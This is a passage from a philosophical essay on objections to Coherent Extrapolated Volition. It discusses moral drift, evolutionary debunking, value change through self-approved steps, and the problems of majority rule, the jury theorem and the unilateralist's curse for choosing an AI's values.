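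The coin tosses go on after her death, so people thirty decades in the future will typically be 5.5 steps away from her as well. If she could see them, she would think morals had decayed. *For the past in some ways we are moral degenerates* defines progress as any movement of other people's values towards ours, or of the world towards our preferences. It defines degeneration as any drift of people's values away from ours, so she must see degeneration in these future people. The essay predicts both progress and degeneration in the future.

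Yudkowsky also predicted that the future would horrify us. People might abandon private property, for example, or upload everyone into computers whether they liked it or not. He thought some such shock was guaranteed "because things will get better." But the coin-toss society would shock us in the same way without getting any better.

Unlike the coin tosses in the model, real moral change depends partly on evolved feelings and the accidents of which cultures prospered, but also on argument, which sometimes corrects mistakes. Even a weak correction can outweigh chance in the long run if it always pushes the same way. If the model includes an average push of a tenth of a step per decade, the push moves the society ten steps in a hundred decades, about as far as chance typically would. Over longer periods, the push has a larger effect than chance. This gives defenders of the criterion some support,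 but they still have to show that reflection pushes steadily in one direction and that the direction is good.

Evolutionary debunking arguments give a reason to doubt both. Dale and Saad explain them with a thought experiment inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have produced the belief either way. A debunking argument treats natural selection as the pill:

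1. Natural selection did much to shape our values.
2. Natural selection does not track moral truth. As the philosopher Sharon Street argues, there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce.
3. Our values are therefore unjustified, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were correct.

This matters for extrapolation because reflection has to start from the values people already have and test them against one another. If all of a person's beliefs about trees came from pills, she could remove the contradictions among them, but the remaining beliefs would still come from pills. Dale and Saad describe an "Ambitious" argument that our values are deeply mistaken and that there is no path we could know of from them to the right ones. The argument also applies to an AI ordered to find and follow the true moral theory, since choosing that order is itself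 a moral judgement.

The ambitious argument would count equally against fixing today's values in an AI and extrapolating them, because today's values have the same origin, so a critic cannot use it to favor today's values over future ones. Dale and Saad also call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial" and consider those that target all moral values at once arguably the least plausible. We may do better to reject such an argument than to overhaul so much of what we believe, and some philosophers object that the same reasoning would undermine many beliefs outside ethics.

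Narrower debunking arguments can even help the case for extrapolation. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution discredits egoism but not impartial benevolence. Another argument tries to debunk people's preference for their own species. If such arguments succeed, they identify particular values that a reflective person should trust less, and an AI extrapolating her wishes could take that into account.

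Dale and Saad doubt that anti-realists can ignore debunking, even though on their view there is no independent truth for evolution to miss. Suppose that the moral facts are determined by the attitudes people would have after full information and reflection, and that someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop the belief on learning how it evolved, then evidence about its evolution is evidence against it. CEV could accommodate this result, because it extrapolates what people would want after learning such things. Dale and Saad also have a more fundamental worry, which is that evolution may have misled us about the theory that moral facts depend on our attitudes, since that theory is usually put forward as true whatever our attitudes are.

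### Moral decisions as choices

A physicist in 1930 was better informed than Newton about the same thing, because he knew Newton's results, knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit them, and could explain why. A country deciding how much liberty to give up for safety is in a different position. A later generation will know more about what each policy does, but even when it knows all the effects, it must still decide how much liberty and safety matter. Its grandparents were not trying to measure something and failing when they made that decision. Two generations with the same facts could weigh liberty and safety differently, and neither need have overlooked anything.

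Yudkowsky concedes much of this. If there is a single theory of what matters, the same for everybody, the only way he knows to find it is to keep working on the question, and he intends CEV to extrapolate that work. But he thinks such a theory quite unlikely to exist, so people will have to "find the answer the hard way, by making the decision." They cannot ask their volitions for the answer if asking is the only way they know of getting one, so the extrapolated people would have to make the decision themselves.

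He also accepts that different starting procedures, each of them satisfactory, might lead to different stable results. An AI could survey those results to see whether one stood out as best. If none did, and each was best by its own criterion, his response is "okay. Whatever", provided that people end up somewhere nice to live. Astronomers, by contrast, would not accept three incompatible values for the distance to the sun.

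People can still decide well or badly. Someone who chooses in a rage, or without knowing the consequences, chooses worse by standards she probably accepts herself, and extrapolation is meant to correct for that. Yudkowsky's concession matters because an AI that correctly predicts my choice may take that choice away from me, whereas correctly predicting what I would discover saves me the work. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's essay on CEV, discussed below, drew on the philosopher Hilary Putnam to make the related point that when a person's preferences leave something open, she may value settling it by her own free will.

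CEV partly allows for this by leaving options open where humanity's course is unpredictable. But a choice is still a choice when others can predict it. A woman's friends may be quite sure that she will forgive her brother, but she would still object if one of them forgave him on her behalf.

### When each stage approves the next

Defenders of extrapolation can try to avoid the question of moral truth by relying on consent. A person changes only in ways she wants to change, the new person does the same, and the process continues until nobody wants any further change. But even if each stage approves of the next, the last may not be better than the first.

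Take Nora, who goes through four sets of values about honesty.

| Stage | How Nora behaves | What she wants to change |
|---|---|---|
| A | She tells small lies to spare her friends' feelings. | She wants to lie less, because her friends deserve better. |
| B | She never lies, but she keeps unwelcome opinions to herself. | She wants to stop hiding behind silence. |
| C | She volunteers every opinion, though affection tempts her to soften it. | She wants to lose the affection that tempts her. |
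| D | She says whatever is true and cares about nobody's feelings. | She wants no further change. |

Nobody deceives or forces Nora at any step. At A she would welcome becoming B, at B she would welcome becoming C, and at C she would welcome becoming D. Yet Nora at A would be appalled to see Nora at D, because she wanted to be honest to be a better friend, and at D she no longer wants friends.

The inference fails because Nora's standard changes at each step. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, then Ann is taller than Cal, because all three comparisons use the same measure. In Nora's case, B is better than A by A's standard, C is better than B by B's, and D is better than C by C's. This does not imply that D is better than A by A's standard or by any other single standard. D meets its own standard, but a fanatic's values can do the same, so this does not show that D is better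 than A either.

In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong (2013) imagines his values changing in stages. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more. Armstrong 2 becomes perfectly impartial between humans and cares more about animals. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should come before animals, and extends equal concern to every sentient creature. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too ill-defined and values all living things. Armstrong 5 cannot separate living from non-living things because of viruses, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. Armstrong 6 decides that anything can be beautiful to the right beholder, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, and concludes that he should try to wipe out all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

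Armstrong claims only that his values could go this way, not that they would. He sees no reason to defer to Armstrong 7 merely because those values grew out of his own, since torture could also make him accept almost any values. He considers the objection that Armstrong 7 is different because he lies at the end of a path Armstrong would want to follow. Armstrong replies that, now he knows where the path leads, he wants a different one. Perhaps he should be less altruistic, leave his own motives alone, or stop learning. All three changes look bad in themselves, but he would rather accept one of them than become Armstrong 7. Where his initial and later values conflict greatly, he wants the initial ones to take priority.

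Yudkowsky used a short dialogue in the comments to press Armstrong on where the sequence went wrong. In it, he shows the sequence to a young AI as an example of how CEV should not work, and the AI asks him to identify the first forbidden transition and state a general rule prohibiting it. In a continuation by another commenter, cousin_it, the human admits that he is not smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter, and the AI asks for a general rule about which upgrades are safe. People need to recognise improvements in order to improve safely, but they may have to improve before they can recognise them.

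The commenters disagreed about where the mistake was. One blamed the first transition and another the last. A third pointed out that "valuing all worthwhile things" is circular, and that a more intelligent Armstrong should have noticed. That is a fair criticism of Armstrong's story, but it would not help Nora, who does not make that error.

Letting the original person approve or reject every later stage would stop Armstrong 7, but another commenter observed that it would also stop a profound racist from ever becoming less racist. That commenter suggested allowing only two or three steps at first. Someone else proposed simulating an argument between the first self and the last, and accepting the last only if it convinced the first. But the last self might win by hypnosis or clever manipulation. To exclude those methods, the AI would need to know what counts as fair persuasion, which is partly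 a moral question.

Nora's case suggests a different rule, one that forbids any change that would destroy the reason for an earlier change. She set out to be more honest because her friends deserved it, and becoming D would destroy that reason. But if a man took up charity to please God and later came to care about the poor for their own sake, the rule would still forbid him to give up his first motive.

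Treating the first self's horror as proof that the last self is worse would be just as wrong. In a comment on Armstrong's essay, Lukas Gloor imagined an eighteenth-century white man who refuses to grant rights to black people because women would be next. The man is right about what would follow, but that gives him no good reason to refuse. Gloor concluded that the first self should have no vote on the outcome until it has gone through all the arguments. He did think that something had gone wrong in Armstrong's sequence, but he blamed the bad reasoning at each step rather than where the sequence ended. Approval at every step does not show whether a chain of changes has led to moral improvement or to corruption.

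Dale and Saad find the same weakness in AIs. An AI with some leeway in how it responds to debunking arguments might keep acceptable values after any one argument but lose them after a series. For example, it might rightly give up a bias towards humans because that bias came from tribal feeling, and then stop treating friends and family as important for the same reason. Dale and Saad recommend that powerful AIs err on the side of changing their values too little, and that human overseers be able to correct them. A wrong change could be catastrophic, while people may be able to make up for a missed improvement later. This argument supports Armstrong's caution without assuming that today's values are right, though it helps only if somebody remains able and willing to make the correction.

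Armstrong also suggested counting the endpoints that extrapolation could reach. If very many different starting values led to only a few endpoints, the procedure would be determining the outcome more than the starting values were. Cousin_it replied that this might instead mean that objective morality exists. Armstrong then supposed ten trillion starting points and a thousand endpoints, which he thought would refute moral realism and show that the procedure was flawed. A later commenter did not see why, since most searches have far fewer good solutions than starting points.

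The exchange implies that agreement after extrapolation, which the convergence criterion relies on, has at least two possible explanations. People may converge because they have all noticed the same thing, or because the procedure would have led almost anyone to the same conclusion. To tell which, designers would have to vary the procedure as well as the people and check whether the agreement persisted.

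### The forager and the mathematician

In the cases so far, the person has at least chosen how to change. The forum essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggests that extrapolation might instead produce somebody else's values. It compares a hunter-gatherer, who wants to kill plenty of game and become chief, with a computer scientist. The scientist wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could end up with every cell off. In other circumstances the hunter-gatherer might have become a vegetarian mathematician. The essay argues that circumstances determine a person's values and that there is no set of values a person "really" wants. It therefore rejects the reply that the hunter-gatherer already wants to solve abstract problems but does not know it yet.

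Yudkowsky's Fred is a forager too, and Yudkowsky asked whether today's Fred would recognise the later Freds who had rejected so many of his people's beliefs. Fred's years of education under extrapolation would give him new aims as well as new facts, and a different but equally truthful education might give him different aims. One of Armstrong's commenters added that nobody can take in all knowledge, so the AI must choose what to teach and in what order. A hundred true, heartwarming stories might make a person care more about others, while a hundred true stories of people mistreating one another might make her care less.

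A commenter replied that the forager essay rests on a misreading of the proposal, in which the extrapolated Fred is asked what the earlier Fred should want, rather than what he now wants for himself. People often recommend films they don't want to see again, and a mathematician could likewise recommend good hunting to a hunter.

This deals with the fear that Fred would wake up to find his world arranged for mathematicians, but only if the adviser still cares about Fred in a way that Fred could accept. Armstrong 7 would also have advice for Armstrong 1. Another commenter imagined humans designing a paradise for dogs by removing their urge to dominate and teaching them to make art. The dogs probably would not complain afterwards. Someone replied that not complaining afterwards is different from willingly choosing the change, and an adviser with new values can easily confuse the two.

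In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The essay also asks whether an agent who used to cooperate, but starts to betray after studying game theory, has learned to pursue his goal more effectively or has exchanged it for another. A commenter answered that the agent can change his mind only by learning a better way to get what he already wants, or by becoming confused. That is true of someone whose goals are fixed and clear before he starts, but the forager objection is about people whose goals are not yet fixed or clear.

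If the objection is right about how much depends on education, CEV has a limited answer. In Yudkowsky's terms, a volition that varies with education has a wide spread, and the AI should not act on it with any confidence. The AI could therefore do little for Fred on questions such as hunting and mathematics. It could still act on wishes he would hold after almost any education, such as the wish that the solar system not be filled with paperclips. Extrapolation would decide fewer questions, but it could still rule out disasters that almost nobody could come to want.

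### Progress without moral truth

Progress can also be measured from where people started, without assuming a destination. A doctor can know that a patient is recovering without having any idea of perfect health. Philosophers such as Philip Kitcher have applied this idea to morality. On this approach, people make moral progress when they overcome a fault or limitation in their judgement, provided that the change stays justified as they make further justified changes. A moral anti-realist can accept this, because people can recognise many of these faults by standards they already hold.

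Factual error is the clearest case. Someone who approves of beating children because he thinks it makes them honest has a reason to change his mind if he learns it does not. Inconsistency is harder, because people can resolve it in more than one way. A woman who thinks it wrong to eat dogs but fine to eat pigs would be equally consistent if she gave up pork or started eating dogs. Bias is harder still. A landlord's views on tenants' rights deserve less trust because his income depends on those rights. But Michael Smith found he could not define groupthink or arrogance without assuming which moral conclusions were correct, and the same may be true of bias. Love for one's children affects judgement as strongly as money does, and most people would not want to correct for it entirely.

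The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell describe another kind of progress, in which people are released from moral rules they never needed. *De-Moralization and the Evolution of Invalid Moral Norms* points out that people can still feel bound by a rule after the law and their neighbours have stopped enforcing it, and that this sometimes does them great material and psychological harm. A person brought up to think dancing sinful may feel guilty about it for life, even in a town where everyone else dances. Buchanan and Powell count release from such rules as progress "at least for any conception of moral progress that values liberty." Someone who values obedience above liberty could therefore accept every fact about the guilty dancer and still not see the end of the guilt as progress.

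This approach does offer a test that approval alone could not, since each change must remove a fault that somebody can name. Nora's change from C to D fails this test because it corrects no false belief or contradiction. She gives up her affection because it gets in the way of candour, so she is choosing between two things she values. Armstrong 4 fails the test as well. The boundary of sentience is vague, but it is still consistent to care more about a dog than a fern, just as it is consistent to distinguish day from night even though dusk falls between them.

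An AI that applied the test would stop sooner than one that followed every wish for self-improvement. It would correct people's factual mistakes, and perhaps their clearest inconsistencies and biases, and then reach questions that only a decision can settle. The objection holds for those questions, and Yudkowsky's own remark about making the decision supports it. Reflective people might still agree on an answer, but they would be choosing it together. Their agreement could make the answer fairer or easier to live with, but it would not show that people who chose differently were mistaken.

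### What the objection does to the other two

A critic who denies moral progress may also want to claim that majorities can be wrong and that nobody may override a person's authority over her own life. These are moral claims with the same sort of history as the ones she rejects. If natural selection discredits every moral belief, it also discredits belief in minority rights and autonomy. If moral views only ever spread by drift, so did the idea that individuals should choose their own way of life. A critic who relies on either argument cannot herself claim that an AI following the majority would be doing wrong. She can only point out that defenders of majorities have the same problem.

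Someone who thinks that moral decisions are choices is better placed to defend minority rights. She can commit to them and resist a majority that rejects them without claiming to have discovered anything. But she can call the majority mistaken only if it relies on a false belief, such as the belief that some group does not feel pain.

If knowledge alone cannot settle a moral decision, the autonomy objection becomes somewhat stronger, because nobody, including an AI, can claim the right to decide for others on the ground that they know the answer. But it does not follow that each person should decide for herself. People who agreed that nobody knows best could still toss a coin, take a vote or obey the strongest, so a critic who favors individual choice has to defend it as a separate moral claim.

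## The objection that moral decisions should not depend on majority votes

Yudkowsky wrote that coherence in CEV is "not a simple question of a majority vote", and that a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference of 10%. He still let numbers count, and in some cases they would decide the outcome alone.

### How far coherence differs from a vote

Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing how many people hold a wish against how strongly they hold it. One illustrative formula multiplies the share of people who hold a wish by its strength, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the 60% hold their wish with a strength of 0.1, the 10% hold theirs with a strength of 0.9, and everybody else is indifferent.

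- The majority's wish scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.
- The minority's wish scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

The minority wins, although it would lose a vote by six to one. The formula leaves out muddle, which would weaken the majority further.

If the majority cared a little more, at a strength of 0.2, it would score 0.12 and win, though its members would still care far less than their opponents. A small enough minority loses however much it cares. If 95% of people hold a wish with a strength of 0.1, they score 0.095, while the other 5% score only 0.05 at the full strength of 1. Counting every objection double would raise the minority's score to 0.10, just enough to win. Yudkowsky's provisional rule is that a "no" outweighs a "yes", but he does not say by how much.

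Yudkowsky also openly defended some majority rule. To people who feared a tyranny of the majority, he replied, "are you sure you don't want a tyranny of the 95% majority?" He was thinking of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human being. That idea comes from its genes and its parents, so an AI that extrapolated only the infant's own mind might let it develop into something its parents would not recognise as a person. Yudkowsky expected most people to want the infant rescued from this. He accepted that a wiser humanity might side with the few who would let the infant develop that way, and said the extrapolated majority would then correct his mistake.

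Infants are a favourable case for Yudkowsky, because almost everyone thinks that adults may overrule them. It is much harder to justify overruling a competent adult in the 5%. Yudkowsky also considered that case, imagining that he discovered he belonged to a 5% whose philosophy worked out to pure libertarianism, and that he had thrown away the one chance to free humanity. He responded "the hell with it", because the outcome would still be better than being dead. He is entitled to take that risk for himself, but the rest of the 5% never agreed to it.

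Yudkowsky's own objection to voting is different. He thought direct voting was a bad idea for now because people's decisions do not match their volitions, as when Fred asked for the wrong box. He expected CEV to turn gradually into direct voting as people became wise enough for their decisions and volitions to agree. His objection is therefore to voters' ignorance, whereas someone who objects to settling moral questions by counting votes would also object to a vote among wise people.

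### What is wrong with counting

Suppose a hundred people vote 51 to 49 that a certain punishment is just, and the next day two of the majority change their minds. If majority approval made the punishment just, it would have become unjust overnight, although nothing about the punishment or the prisoner had changed. Defenders of convergence can say that they mean the settled views of reflective people, which do not change overnight. But the punishment's justice would still depend on which side two wavering people ended up taking.

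Few supporters of democracy believe that a majority vote makes a decision morally right. They value voting as a way to decide what to do when people disagree, and they expect the losers to win on other occasions. But the same people can lose every time. Suppose the hundred people make ten decisions, each by 60 votes to 40. If the sides are shuffled each time, each person can expect to win about six times. If the same sixty people always vote together, the other forty lose all ten decisions, even though the votes were counted accurately and weighted equally.

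In a democracy, a permanent minority can still try to persuade others and wait for the next election. Under CEV, it would have less hope of changing the outcome, because the AI would already have predicted what everyone would think after hearing the minority's best arguments. If the minority still lost, it could expect to gain nothing by making those arguments in public. There might also be no further elections if the AI had a decisive lead over everyone else.

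### A mild majority and a powerful machine

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, describes how badly majority voting could go. He starts from the Condorcet criterion, which requires a voting rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-to-one vote. He imagines a powerful AI that applies such a rule to the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. Of these people, 51% agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible.

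The AI would hurt the minority, because that option beats every alternative by 51 to 49 and the Condorcet criterion takes no account of how much the winners care or how much the losers suffer. Cederborg points out that in ordinary politics the same majority would probably leave the minority alone. No government can suddenly begin oppressing 49% of the population without difficulty or risk, and people who only slightly prefer persecution will not vote for it if it means civil war. Constitutions and informal checks also restrain elected officials. Voting rules that work tolerably among humans may depend on those restraints, which a sufficiently powerful AI would remove.

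Coherence handles this case better than a vote. If the majority's mild malice has a strength of 0.05 and the minority's wish to escape has a strength of 1, the scores are 0.51 × 0.05 = 0.0255 and 0.49 × 1 = 0.49, so the minority wins by about nineteen to one. Cederborg's example of a 51% majority is therefore a good argument against plain majority rule but a poor one against Yudkowsky's definition of coherence.

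Weighing the strength of people's wishes creates the opposite danger, because somebody has to put different people's wishes on one scale. One method scores every outcome for each person, then rescales each person's scores so that everyone's have the same variance, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. The AI adds up the rescaled scores for each outcome and picks the one with the highest total. Cederborg imagines Bob, who wants one outcome and considers all the others equally worthless.

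Bob has so much power because rescaling multiplies his numbers far more than most people's. Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes. Before rescaling, Bob gives 1 to his favourite and 0 to the rest, so his variance is about 1/*N*. To raise it to 1, the AI must multiply his numbers by about √*N*. An ordinary person who rates half the outcomes 1 and half 0 has a variance of 1/4, so the AI only doubles her numbers. Bob can therefore outvote about √*N*/2 such people who all rate his favourite outcome 0. With 10²² outcomes, that is 50 billion people, several times the number alive. A superintelligence could easily have more than 10²² outcomes open to it, since each tiny change to a world or to the design of a successor AI counts as a separate outcome.

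Under Yudkowsky's definition of coherence, Bob could not get his way alone, but his strong disagreement might still block everyone else. A designer could limit Bob by capping the strength of anyone's wishes at 1, as in the earlier illustration, but then the 5% could not defeat the 95% either. The more a rule restrains fanatics, the less it can do for small minorities who have good reason to care intensely. Cederborg finds related faults in bargaining schemes such as a moral parliament. Individual vetoes would protect minorities only by letting one person stop everyone else.

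### The jury theorem

The best-known argument that majorities find the truth comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that under certain conditions a majority is more likely to be right than any one of its members. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems*, the conditions are that the group chooses between two options by majority vote and that its members are competent and independent. In the simplest version, each voter has the same probability *p* > 1/2 of being right, and no voter's mistakes make another voter's mistakes more likely.

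Take three voters who are each right 55% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right, which has a probability of 0.55³, or about 0.17, or if exactly two are, which has a probability of 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. Together these come to about 57%, slightly better than a single voter. For 101 voters, one adds up the probabilities of 51 or more correct votes:

P = Σ C(101, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*), for *k* from 51 to 101,

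where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. This comes to about 84%. With 1,001 voters it is over 99.9%.

If each voter is right only 45% of the time, the same formula gives the majority of 101 voters about a 16% chance of being right. The majority of a thousand such voters would almost certainly be wrong.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
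|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 57% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 45% of the time | 43% | 16% | under 0.1% |

So a large majority is strong evidence only if we already know that people tend to be right about the question. In 1800, a voter's chance of being right about slavery depended heavily on where and how they had grown up, and in some places a larger electorate would have made the wrong answer more certain to win.

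In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) explain why this is so hard to check in ethics by comparing moral judgement with face recognition. If people label enough clear photographs of Barack Obama correctly, an AI trained on their labels can recognise him even in a blurred photograph that people find difficult. But if hardly any of those people know the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, the AI may fail to recognise him even in a clear photograph. Testers can discover this failure because they know the photograph shows Rudd. Nobody has confirmed answers to controversial moral questions, so nobody can tell whether such a question is like the blurred photograph of Obama, which the AI can get right, or the photograph of Rudd, which it may get wrong.

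Schuster and Kilov suppose, for example, that people in some society wrongly think it right to endanger the old to protect the young, perhaps because their culture glorifies youth. More judgements from the same people would not help, because they all err in the same direction. Schuster and Kilov assume only that a reasonable person could think this view wrong, not that it is wrong. Such a person would have no reason to trust the crowd about it.

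The theorem also assumes that one option is correct. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls this its main metaphysical assumption. Someone who thinks that moral decisions are choices with no correct answer therefore has no reason to apply the theorem. Even a moral realist faces a circularity problem, which Baum (2020) describes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. To say that crowds choose better values than individuals do, one needs a standard for better values, and that standard cannot come from the crowd.

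Independence is just as doubtful. Suppose that each of the 101 voters simply follows one of five newspapers, which have about equal readerships and are each right 55% of the time. The majority is then right only when at least three newspapers are, and its chance of being right falls from 84% to about 59%. In a working paper with the same title as the chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that independence and competence are in fundamental tension. Shared evidence and discussion make people better informed, but also more likely to be wrong together. Dietrich and Spiekermann also criticise the premises behind the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

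The extrapolated people in CEV grow up together, so their opinions would have little independence left. A single AI would also extrapolate everyone's opinions, so a mistake in its model of human reasoning could push billions of them in the same direction. Eight billion extrapolated people might then provide no more evidence about a moral question than a handful of independent ones. This weakens the claim that coherence is evidence of moral truth, but it does not affect Yudkowsky's own reason for counting everyone, which was fairness.

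### Majorities that contradict themselves

A majority's preferences may be inconsistent even when each voter's preferences are consistent. Baum gives Condorcet's example, in which three people rank three options. The options could be three projects for an AI.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | cure diseases | protect wildlife | explore space |
| Y | protect wildlife | explore space | cure diseases |
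| Z | explore space | cure diseases | protect wildlife |

Suppose an AI follows the majority vote of three people, X, Y and Z. X and Z prefer curing diseases to protecting wildlife. X and Y prefer protecting wildlife to exploring space. Y and Z prefer exploring space to curing diseases. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle. If the AI puts two projects to a vote and then matches the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome.

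A similar thing can happen with moral beliefs. Imagine that Ines, Omar and Ruth consider three claims about angling, and all accept that a hook causes a fish pain.

| Claim | Ines | Omar | Ruth | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish's pain matters morally. | yes | yes | no | yes |
| It is wrong to cause, for sport, any pain that matters morally. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| It is wrong to hook fish for sport. | yes | no | no | no |

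Ines thinks that a fish's pain matters and that it is wrong to cause such pain for sport, so she concludes that hooking fish for sport is wrong. Omar agrees that a fish's pain matters but thinks sport can sometimes justify causing it. Ruth agrees that causing pain that matters is wrong when done for sport, but she doesn't think a fish's pain matters. Each person's views are consistent, but if they vote on each claim separately, the majority will hold inconsistent views, namely that a fish's pain matters, that it is wrong to cause such pain for sport, and that there is nothing wrong with hooking fish for sport.

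An AI that adopted every majority view would believe a contradiction. To avoid this, it could let people vote only on the first two claims and forbid angling, although two of the three people see nothing wrong with it. Or it could let them vote only on the last claim and permit angling, although a majority accepts each premise of an argument against it. The votes on the three claims don't determine which method the AI should use. More reflection may not help, since no one in the example has made a logical or factual mistake.

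Here the convergence criterion has an advantage over majority voting. Claims that everybody accepts can never contradict one another, because any one consistent person believes all of them. A large enough majority also guarantees this. Suppose more than two thirds of people accept each of three claims. Fewer than a third then reject each one, so the people who reject at least one claim cannot add up to everybody, and at least one person must accept all three. If that person is consistent, the claims are too. In general, more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of people must accept each claim to rule out a contradiction that takes *k* claims to produce. The threshold is more than half for two claims and more than two thirds for three, and neither the angling group nor the three project-planners reach two thirds. The 78% that Yudkowsky once mentioned as an illustration would rule out contradictions among up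 to four claims.

An AI that acted only on views shared by more than two thirds of people would not act inconsistently, but it would have no view on anything that fell short of that threshold, including angling as a practice. Its consistency also depends on counting each person equally. If the AI weighed how strongly people held their views, a group that cared intensely could push a claim past the threshold without two thirds of people accepting it, and contradictions could return.

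Weighing how strongly people hold their preferences might still break a cycle. If Z cares enormously about space, while X and Y barely mind which project comes first, exploring space may be the best choice. Baum thinks Yudkowsky's example of the 60% and the 10% hints at this solution. But the AI would then have to compare how strongly different people feel, and some people refuse to trade a value off against anything. In Baum's example, one person thinks nobody may pollute the environment excessively, and another thinks nobody may stop people from driving however they like. An AI that measured both convictions might find that each had infinite strength. It could treat both as finite, but it would then misrepresent what the two people believe.

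### Deferring to a group without believing it

A person who thinks the majority is mistaken can still have good reason to go along with it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give a reason that applies even when everyone is unselfish. They imagine that twenty technologically advanced nations could each cool the earth by releasing sulfate particles into the air. All twenty want what is best for everyone, and each makes its own estimate of the benefits. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead.

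The more nations there are, the greater the chance that at least one will make this mistake. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and each nation's estimate contains a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single nation then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. If *N* nations judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^*N*, or about 58% for five nations and 97% for twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If five nations agreed to abide by a majority vote, the project would go ahead only if at least three made the same mistake, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

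Their general proposal, the principle of conformity, is that people in such situations should be less willing to act alone. They can first share their information and reasoning. They can also correct their estimates by asking what they should believe if everyone else turns out to be less enthusiastic than they are. When neither is practical, they can let the group decide, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." If they can't hold a vote, they can imagine one and act only if they think a majority would approve.

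The argument applies to AI developers who could each build a powerful system with values of their own choosing. If each acted on its own judgement, the one most mistakenly confident in its values might be the first to go ahead. Deferring to a wider group would guard against this without requiring any developer to believe that the group was right.

Majority voting is only one way to get this protection. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the nations could also lift the curse by letting the tallest person decide, because then only one estimate would count. In the example above, that rule would leave a 16% chance of error. Voting does better because it reduces the effect of extreme estimates, as long as people's errors are not all alike. It is also more likely to be widely accepted.

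In the model, everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how much of it the project will produce. Many moral disagreements are different. Someone who thinks animals have no moral standing and someone who thinks they have equal standing are not making random errors in measuring the same quantity. They need another reason to defer to a majority, such as wanting to avoid a fight or to treat each other fairly.

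Some historical cases also support the objection. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed that the American position in Vietnam was hopeless. Most officials with access to the papers presumably thought he should not, so deferring to an imagined vote among them would have stopped him. Much of what people now consider progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissidents who turned out to be right better than those who did harm. They add that earlier societies may have been so deferential that some rashness was useful. Ellsberg might also have won a vote that included the public.

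The last reply makes the principle depend on who gets a vote. Bostrom and colleagues find arguments both for enlarging the electorate and for restricting it. If two of three people able to launch a project want to do so, but almost all of the millions it would affect think it harmful, a vote among the three seems too narrow. But a nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably should not vote, because it asks others to make a sacrifice that it won't make itself. They also warn that a power to block can be as harmful as a power to act. One permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution that all the others support, and the most pessimistic member may be the one that is wrong.

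### Politics and legitimacy

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who has proposed that AIs should serve human happiness, thinks that politics must ultimately settle the values of intelligent machines. A reviewer of one of his papers objected that few ethicists would recommend settling an ethical dispute by vote. Hibbard answered that most ethicists in democracies support democracy and understand that societies settle high-stakes ethical questions politically, with ethicists helping to inform the debate. The reviewer had also mentioned the gun lobby's resistance to regulation, which Hibbard took as an example of this political process.

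The reviewer and Hibbard were partly addressing different questions. An ethicist does not find out whether gun ownership is wrong by taking a vote, as the reviewer said. But Hibbard was right that a country must have some gun law while people disagree, and that somebody must have the authority to make it. A vote can provide that authority without settling whether gun ownership is wrong.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that Yudkowsky's proposal had too little politics in it. He read it as advice to ignore political argument over the design of AI, and doubted that a small institute following that advice would affect what larger organisations built. He preferred continuing interaction between a superintelligence and humanity to an AI that worked out a final collective volition in advance. "Final" is too strong, since Yudkowsky did allow the output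 to be replaced later. But a process that keeps asking real people what they want gives another chance to be heard to a minority that has just lost, which a prediction of their wishes cannot do.

Schuster and Kilov distinguish two kinds of reason for accepting a decision one disagrees with. One is that the decision is probably correct, as when a patient accepts a surgeon's judgement. The other is that it came from a fair procedure, as when a voter accepts that her candidate lost. Either would be enough, and they ask whether current methods of giving AI systems moral views provide either.

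Schuster and Kilov mainly criticise crowdsourcing, in which researchers collect moral judgements from many people and train an AI to find patterns in them. One such project, Delphi, learned to label actions as acceptable or wrong. Another, the Moral Machine, asked people around the world whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Schuster and Kilov think crowdsourcing isn't democratic, even though everyone affected could in principle take part. To explain why, they compare two ways to decide whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for an organ.

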